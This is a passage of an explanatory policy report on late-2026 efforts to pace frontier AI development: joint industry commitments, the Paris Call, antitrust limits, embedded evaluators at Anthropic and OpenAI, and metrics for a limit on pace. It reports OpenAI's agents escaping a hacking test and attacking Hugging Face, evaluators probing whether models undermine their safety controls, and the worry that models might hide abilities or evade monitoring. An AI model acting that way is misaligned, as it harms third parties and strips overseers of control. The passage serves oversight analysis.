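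Withholding a release does not slow research. Anthropic kept using Mythos Preview internally and building its successors. Withholding the model gave the public some time to prepare but did not reduce the danger from models inside the laboratory. OpenAI's pause in training was more relevant to that danger, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test, not from a public product.

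A trailing developer can sometimes give the public more time to prepare than the leader can. Suppose a developer withholds a closed model, rivals' safeguards hold, and the best open-weight developer will match the model in six months. If the open-weight developer then waits another four months before publishing its weights, the public has ten months to prepare, provided no other open-weight developer is close behind. Moonshot's decision to weaken one ability is a small step of this kind. The Seoul commitments define frontier AI narrowly, so they could leave out a trailing open-weight developer.

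### What the cases leave out

The public hears about accidents much more often than about the ones companies prevent. If a developer spends three extra weeks on tests, then finds and repairs a dangerous fault, it may release the model without explanation, and outsiders would not know about the delay or the harm it prevented. A list of known incidents can therefore make the industry look more reckless than it is.

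Some accidents also stay hidden. Anthropic took about seven months to find its fourth incident. In OpenAI's case, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and published its disclosure three days before OpenAI's alert. A victim with weaker security might not have noticed it, and OpenAI might then have taken longer to discover what its agents had done.

The record also depends on who is willing to talk. OpenAI features in many of these cases partly because its current and former employees have spoken to reporters, so a company with quieter staff could have made the same mistakes without anyone knowing. In October 2026, three former safety researchers said that OpenAI had dismissed them for giving warnings. The company denied that safety was the reason, according to CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026). Whoever is right, the dispute may discourage employees elsewhere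 from speaking.

Outside investigators face a similar difficulty. METR took no payment for its work on the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions.

METR now wants companies to record such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate why the agents misbehaved in the worst ones. To find out whether competition influenced the managers, the researchers would also need launch schedules and internal messages for both the releases that went wrong and those that went well.

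## Joint commitments and proposals to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then improve too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that industry and society might need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. They thought no company could solve this problem alone, so they asked the US government for help.

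The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, so even someone who thought a slowdown premature could sign. This may explain why the list included such senior people from competing companies. Among them were the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. (Fudenberg and Koh give a higher count of 1,386, probably because more people signed later.)

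Some signatories wanted to go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

### Amodei's three steps

In mid-September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies continue training models but take enough time to make them safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they are. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now believed that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

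Two things had changed Amodei's mind. One was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The other was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

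That claim about speed is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's system card from the start of the same month, in which the company judged that progress had returned to its earlier pace after a one-time jump. Amodei may have been thinking of unreleased models or of other companies. His worry about the attack doesn't depend on progress having sped up, since even the earlier pace was fast.

| Step | Who commits to it | What Amodei asks of others |
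|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, immediately and whatever its rivals do | Governments should require the same of every frontier developer |
| Coordination within democracies | Nobody yet | Companies should agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle |
| Global coordination | Nobody yet | Democratic governments should seek agreements with authoritarian ones and work out how to verify them |

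Anthropic therefore committed to monitoring by embedded evaluators, but it has not committed to slowing down or set a limit on its pace of development. These evaluators could confirm that a company was keeping to such a limit, and Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise about pace.

According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought the most feasible international agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thought an agreement to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be hardest. He compared such limits to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent.

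Anthropic's one firm commitment was to use embedded evaluators. Within days, Sam Altman of OpenAI, its closest rival, called them a "great idea" and said his company would do the same. Altman also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, and added that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that he and Altman both responded favourably to the plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had taken a similar position before the essay appeared. In a comment on the July statement, Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, named him among the leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down. A company can hold these opinions about what the industry should be able to do while continuing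 at full speed.

### What six companies signed at the White House

On 29 September, about two weeks after the essay, President Trump and six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

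Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the text. It calls for four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. It must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
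2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and outside auditors.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and good practice. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but committed to them regardless.

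These controls address several of the failures behind the attack on Hugging Face. An internal checking team or an outside auditor should have noticed that OpenAI was not monitoring its hacking tests. A board committee with its own sources of information might have acted on the employees' warnings.

The companies left important details open, such as how much access evaluators get. One company could hire an evaluator for two weeks and show it a few systems, while another gave its evaluator permanent access to everything, and both could claim to have kept the commitment. The auditor also assesses only whether controls are "operating as intended", so it could pass a company whose controls work as designed but are too weak for its newest model. The text calls for "robust" controls, but the company decides what counts as robust.

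The four layers don't limit how fast a company may develop its models, and Gan's model suggests that competing companies would use part of the extra safety from audits to go faster. The agreement also has no penalty for companies that break it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Existing law might still have some effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives the public about its practices. That gives companies a reason to describe their audits accurately, but little reason to make them thorough.

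Anthropic and OpenAI have since taken the clearest steps towards outside assessment. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Both companies had promised embedded evaluators before the White House meeting, so they would probably have taken these steps without the Joint Commitment.

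The signatories could make the rest of the agreement easier to check. Each could name the members of its board committee, say how often the committee meets the outside auditor without managers present, and publish how many problems remain unfixed. These disclosures would do little commercial harm because they wouldn't help a rival build a better model.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, six weeks after the White House meeting, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

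The signatories wanted to encourage the use of AI as well as make it safer, and a government could sign up to both aims without wanting AI companies to slow down. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes AI as an unprecedented source of economic, scientific and social progress. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories aim to "lay the necessary foundations for safe adoption" and accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) likewise opens with the aim of making advanced AI widely available.

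The companies promised ways to shut models down, outside testing "where appropriate", and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the agreement was too weak.

The words "where appropriate" weaken the promise of testing, because someone has to decide when a test is appropriate, and a company close to a launch has a reason to decide against one. President Macron had described firmer proposals. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports him saying that about 50 participants in talks held in Paris and online, including heads of government and leaders of major AI companies, supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts and accountability for developers.

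A shutdown mechanism is useful only if someone decides to use it, and OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the hacking test in June. Shared alerts could help more with that problem, since a warning from another company might persuade staff to take a strange signal seriously.

| Test | Joint Commitment | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: does it reach every developer whose models could do the damage? | Six US companies, without Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer | Ten companies and six countries, without Google, Meta, the United States or China |
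| Speed: can the rules keep up with the models? | General wording that should not age quickly, and regular meetings to develop standards | Alerts could spread warnings quickly, but there are no deadlines |
| Binding force: what happens to a company that breaks its promise? | No penalty and no enforcer | No common risk limit to enforce; CeSIA says it lacks teeth |

OpenAI and Anthropic signed both agreements. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call but had agreed to outside audits in the White House agreement, so together the two agreements cover most of the leading Western developers. Both are weakest on enforcement. A company that found its rivals breaking either agreement could complain publicly but would have no formal way to make them comply.

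### What competition law allows

Some of the cooperation Amodei wants could be illegal. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds as illegal almost automatically, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

| Kind of cooperation | Example | Antitrust risk |
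|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | One company warns the others about a new jailbreak | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Common safety standards | All use the same test for help with biological weapons | Usually low, but higher if the standard shuts out smaller rivals |
| Agreed limits on pace | Three companies agree not to release a more capable model for six months | High, because it resembles an agreement to limit output |

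A company that shares a jailbreak report helps a rival fix a flaw without revealing its own planned prices or launch dates. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange such reports. Common standards are usually lawful too, because customers get safer products and the companies still compete on everything else.

Standards become a problem when large companies write rules that only they can afford to follow. Suppose a required test costs $20 million. That would add 2 percent to the cost of a billion-dollar model and 40 percent to the cost of a $50 million one, even if the smaller model posed much less danger. A standard could avoid this by requiring the test only for models with dangerous capabilities.

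Agreeing on pace is much riskier, and good intentions might not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheaper and more dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down would need a similar argument, that racing one another makes their products dangerous.

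The law lets a company slow down alone, and several companies can generally slow down at once if each decides independently, without an agreement. But a company that pauses without an agreement cannot be sure its rivals will do the same. This uncertainty is a large part of what makes pausing expensive, so restraint without an agreement is the most expensive kind. Companies would find an agreement to slow down together easiest to accept, but making one could expose them to legal risk.

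Some ways around this don't require a general exemption. Competitors may lobby together for a law that slows them all. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement. A government can ask one company at a time for a delay, as US officials did with GPT-5.6, so that rivals don't have to make a deal with each other.

A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would change how antitrust law treats safety cooperation between AI companies. Such a change would matter most if it covered limits on the pace of AI development, since companies can already exchange warnings at little legal risk. It would not fully protect them abroad, because the European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition. That ban can apply to an agreement between American companies if it affects the European market.

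### Whether an exemption would protect a cartel

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that slow down together can pay for fewer training runs, sell their existing models for longer and worry less about losing customers to a better product. They would gain these benefits even if the danger were imaginary, so they have a motive to exaggerate it. Altman's remark that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption also suggests that most safety work can go ahead without one.

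An agreed limit on pace would not necessarily be bad for the public. In Gan's model, most of the danger disappears when companies stop competing to be first. A competition authority could see the same change as rivals giving up an important form of competition. Customers would get better models later and might pay more for them, but they would face less risk of a catastrophe. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how large the risk is, which the companies and their critics disagree about.

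Congress could make it harder for companies to form a cartel by allowing agreements only on the development of the most capable models and continuing to ban any discussion of prices. It could also require a government official to attend the meetings and the terms to be published, and set the antitrust exemption to expire after two years unless Congress renewed it. New companies should be able to join on the same terms.

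The type of limit also affects who benefits. Letting every company improve its models by the same amount each year would preserve the leader's lead, while a ceiling on capability would let the others catch up, so the leader would give up the most. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which he thinks is winning the race. That could be true of an equal limit on the rate of progress, but a leader's support for a ceiling would be good evidence that it was sincere.

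### China, self-regulation and the case for law

The White House does not want the United States to lose its lead over China because of a slowdown. The vice president said at the September event that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump vowed the same day not to "stifle" the technology.

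The worry about China is serious, because the American lead in publicly available models is only about three months by Raschka's estimate. If Chinese developers kept going at the current pace, that lead would last three months if American companies stopped, but 15 months if they continued at 80 percent of that pace. This supports Amodei's view that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, and they accuse Chinese rivals of copying their technology, so an American slowdown might slow China somewhat too.

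Fifteen months could still be too short if safety researchers needed several years, and in that case a slowdown would work only if China joined it. The White House has a good argument against a long pause by the United States alone, but the argument is weaker against a modest slowdown and doesn't apply to better monitoring.

Supporters of self-regulation can point out that six fierce competitors accepted outside audits and board oversight while Congress remained deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that new technology and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report on AI. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the agreement a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. David Sacks, an AI adviser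 to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Trump's defence of self-regulation is less convincing. He told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into the models because they were so complex. If so, the outside auditors in the agreement he had just signed will struggle too. The companies were more modest about what they had achieved. Duball and Basu (2026) report in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Zuckerberg and Amodei each called the agreement "a start".

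Critics think joint commitments can only be a start without a law. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, wants AI companies to make decisions in the public interest. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race would reduce the harm, because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions (the hazard externality).

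Karpf makes the most specific objection. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors. He argues that this kind of monitoring does not work without government enforcement and the threat of heavy fines. He expects Anthropic to revise its proposals if they get in its way, as it revised its promise to pause.

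The critics are right that a voluntary agreement gives a company an easy way out when restraint becomes expensive. But requiring audits by law would not slow anyone down by itself. A law that copied the Joint Commitment word for word and added fines would make the audits more reliable but leave the companies free to race. To slow the race, the critics need a law that limits how fast companies develop AI or makes them pay for the risk they impose on others. Such a law would run directly into the White House's objection about China.

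### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, more prominent people criticised Anthropic, the company that had argued most loudly for pacing, in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center's *AISN #86* reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

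The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had given Anthropic its highest grade in July. The grade was only a C+, so Tegmark can consistently think Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and still not safe. AI safety researchers signed, and so did accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. Both groups can agree that Anthropic's warnings conflict with its conduct, but many of the researchers would want it to stop racing, while an accelerationist might prefer that it drop the warnings. A thousand signatures are therefore weak evidence of support for any particular policy.

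Amodei had already answered this kind of charge in September. He wrote that if careful companies did not build the technology, humanity would lose its benefits or authoritarian powers would control it. Anthropic has therefore tried to start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety.

This defence depends on whether rivals copy Anthropic's good practices more than its bad ones, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI copied Anthropic's embedded evaluators within about two months, but rivals may also have copied Anthropic's wider adjustment clause. Anthropic's presence at the frontier also adds a strong competitor, which raises the risk in most of the race models.

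The timing strengthened the criticism, because Anthropic sold shares to the public the day after the statement. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) called the offering a record. Karpf had written in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". OpenAI delayed its own offering, and Altman said it would wait until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu reports that OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay did not necessarily slow its research. Going public could make restraint harder for Anthropic, because its new shareholders can sell if a pause hurts its revenue.

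A company that had never warned about self-improving AI could not face this charge of hypocrisy, even if it was building the same thing with fewer safeguards. The critics could avoid rewarding that silence by asking every frontier developer whether it would stop at a stated level of capability if its rivals agreed to do so.

### What had changed by December

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released stronger models in November, after calls for restraint. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the day of the Paris Call and about eight weeks after Amodei's essay. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November.

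Epoch AI's index shows no sign of a slower pace, and neither agreement the companies signed after the essay limits the rate of progress. Some companies may still have slowed down despite the releases, since they might have gone even faster without the debate. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and Amodei never promised to stop releasing models.

Only one of Amodei's three steps, embedded evaluators, had been put into practice, and it was the one that needed no agreement between rivals. The US government had signed a document on domestic audits but had not joined the Paris Call, so neither agreement gave the July signatories the international effort they had requested. Pressure for such an effort was growing outside the companies. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow down AI.

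Anthropic was also still working out what a limit on the pace of development would measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms were the largest contributor to recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the number California's law uses to define a frontier model. A limit on training computation at that level would have let Anthropic release most of its 2026 models on schedule, so an agreement on pace would need to measure what the models can do.

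## Whether outsiders can check what companies do

A frontier developer that agrees to slow down needs a way to know whether its rivals have too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that holding back is worth 10 to a company if its rival also holds back and nothing if the rival races. Racing is worth 4 either way. The company should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival is complying is above 40 percent. If its initial estimate is 30 percent, it races. A rival that reasons the same way also races, and both get 4 instead of the 10 they would have gotten by holding back.

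An inspector can change a company's decision to race. Suppose the company sees a 30 percent chance that its rival is holding back, and the inspector never accuses an honest company. If the inspector would catch 80 percent of cheats, a clean report on the rival raises that chance to about 68 percent, and holding back becomes the better choice. If the inspector would catch only 20 percent, a clean report raises it to just 35 percent, and the company still races. Inspectors therefore have to see enough to find a violation, and rivals have to believe that they do.

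### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

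Embedded evaluators are supposed to fill this gap, but their access varies a lot. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a broader arrangement than the nonprofit research group Transluce does in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks for the first assessment | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
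| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and workspace | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, plus selected tests and records |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may request the removal of non-public information |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
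| Payment | None for the first assessment; free use of models | None; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Power to stop a release | None announced | None; Transluce can take disputes to a board committee |

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. The company also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which get less access and narrower rights to publish.

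OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* divides the work among four groups. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's monitors may have missed. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own safety controls or those of their successors. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

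In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators access like that of employees. Transluce says its own access "is not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

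The rules on conversations with staff could matter more than the missing messages. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring. If employees gave an embedded evaluator a similar warning today and no document backed it up, OpenAI could keep the warning out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

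Still, these terms are better than the ones OpenAI offered a year earlier. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get written approval before they published anything. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of groups and the questions they will study, but concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise.

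These evaluators can publish their findings, but none of them can stop a release, and the company can decide not to invite them back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while its next round of access is still undecided. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. He adds that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify some METR employees from examining Anthropic.

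Gyges is right about the lack of authority, but METR has shown some independence. It had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning about automated research in May, and Anthropic then gave it more access. Companies can turn away government testers too. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September to let the UK AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

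Google, Meta and xAI accepted outside audits in the Joint Commitment, but none of them seems to have a comparable team of resident evaluators, and neither do Mistral or the leading Chinese developers. Google and Meta, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, did give METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but the assessment covered only one month. A month is long enough to study a model, but a company that wanted to break an agreement could wait until the month was over.

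### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

METR's first long assessment inside Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

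METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. The best single estimate, 1.9, comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. That last figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were understated, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

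The factor of 1.9 includes acceleration from all causes, and METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. If that share applies to the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7, which is a little further below Anthropic's threshold of a doubling than 1.9 is.

METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was defensible, but readers who saw only that version could not have known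 how close the estimate was to 2.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the report. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table describing the important evidence it could not discuss. The chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

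Anthropic's reason is fair, because publishing the missing pages could speed up the whole industry if they explain how the company made its research faster. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it would help if someone else read it. A second evaluator or a government office bound to secrecy could do so without passing anything to rivals. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than nothing but not an outside check.

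Redaction is less of a problem for a simple agreement on pace, because a rival only needs to know whether Anthropic has stayed within the limit, not how it trains its models. An evaluator could confirm that in one sentence. METR is well placed to do this because it works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. The public would need more detail to judge whether the limit itself was safe.

OpenAI's new programme has yet to produce comparable findings. Transluce's six weeks run until about mid-January, and Apollo Research's four months will last longer.

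### A standards body for AI developers

Under the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, each company chooses its own inspectors. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an alternative, an industry standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation funded by its members, and most brokerage firms that deal with the public have to join. It writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

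An AI body with the same powers would employ the evaluators itself. It could choose one test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, run it on every member's models during training and before release, and penalise any company that went ahead after its model failed. No member could choose a more lenient evaluator, and each would know that its rivals faced the same test. The body's staff could also read confidential evidence from all the members and publish only whether each had complied.

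FINRA's power to punish would be much harder to reproduce. Brokers fear expulsion because firms outside FINRA generally can't deal with the public. A developer expelled from a voluntary AI body could keep training and selling models. The body would need a law behind it, or at least large customers, such as governments, that refused to buy from non-members.

A body made up only of its founders, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, would leave out Meta, xAI and the Chinese open-weight developers. Smaller companies could also reasonably suspect that the three leaders had written the tests to suit themselves. Government approval of the rules would reduce that risk. The three companies are still in talks, and no developer is currently overseen by such a body.

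### What a limit on pace could measure

Inspectors can enforce a limit on the pace of AI development only if they can measure that pace. The obvious measure is the computing power used in training, because it requires many chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. But a limit on computing power doesn't account for progress in algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^25 in two years. A developer that stayed just under a limit of 10^26 operations could by then train a model far more capable than today's.

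Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because clusters too small to be monitored might soon be able to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covers only "most" of the models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. If so, a limit on computing power could still cover the strongest models, but perhaps not for long.

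On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each developer would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text in the first stage of training, so a lower loss is better. Better algorithms and data reduce the loss, as does more computing power, so it captures progress that a count of operations would miss. Pachocki published the trend in OpenAI's loss from GPT-3.5 up to an unreleased model from November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report.

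Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve science problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

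| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that banned any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their capability scores were 130, 133 and 140.

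The other two drawbacks concern how companies would respond to a limit. A developer could alter its measured loss by changing how it puts together the training or formats the evaluation, or it could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not restrict and which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not the losses themselves. A common limit would first require a common measurement, which evaluators with access to both companies could help develop.

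A capability index avoids the worst of these problems because it scores the finished model, and so reflects progress from algorithms, computing power and reinforcement learning alike. But its tests can saturate, as many of Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview, and its results depend heavily on which models are included. METR's estimate of the acceleration was 1.9 with one set of models and 1.4 with another. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also found that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were becoming harder to measure.

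A limit would also give companies a reason to want low scores. At present they want high ones, so the usual worry is that they train models to do well on benchmarks. Under a limit, an inspector would have to make sure that a model had no hidden abilities that a little more training would bring out. An index can also be calculated only after the company has built the model. By then the company has spent the money and has a powerful system, even if it never releases it.

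It is important to measure progress inside the companies because some models are unreleased. Anthropic's charts include three models that the public cannot use, from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2. Anyone who judged Anthropic's pace from its releases alone would have underestimated it.

Anthropic wants to combine several measurements and share data with OpenAI and others. According to oaoage, the measurements would cover overall capability, the ability to get around monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking how the company divides its computing power, which is the quantity Gan's common rule would restrict. An inspector could check the reported division against records of which jobs ran on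 which chips, without querying a model.

### When models recognise the test

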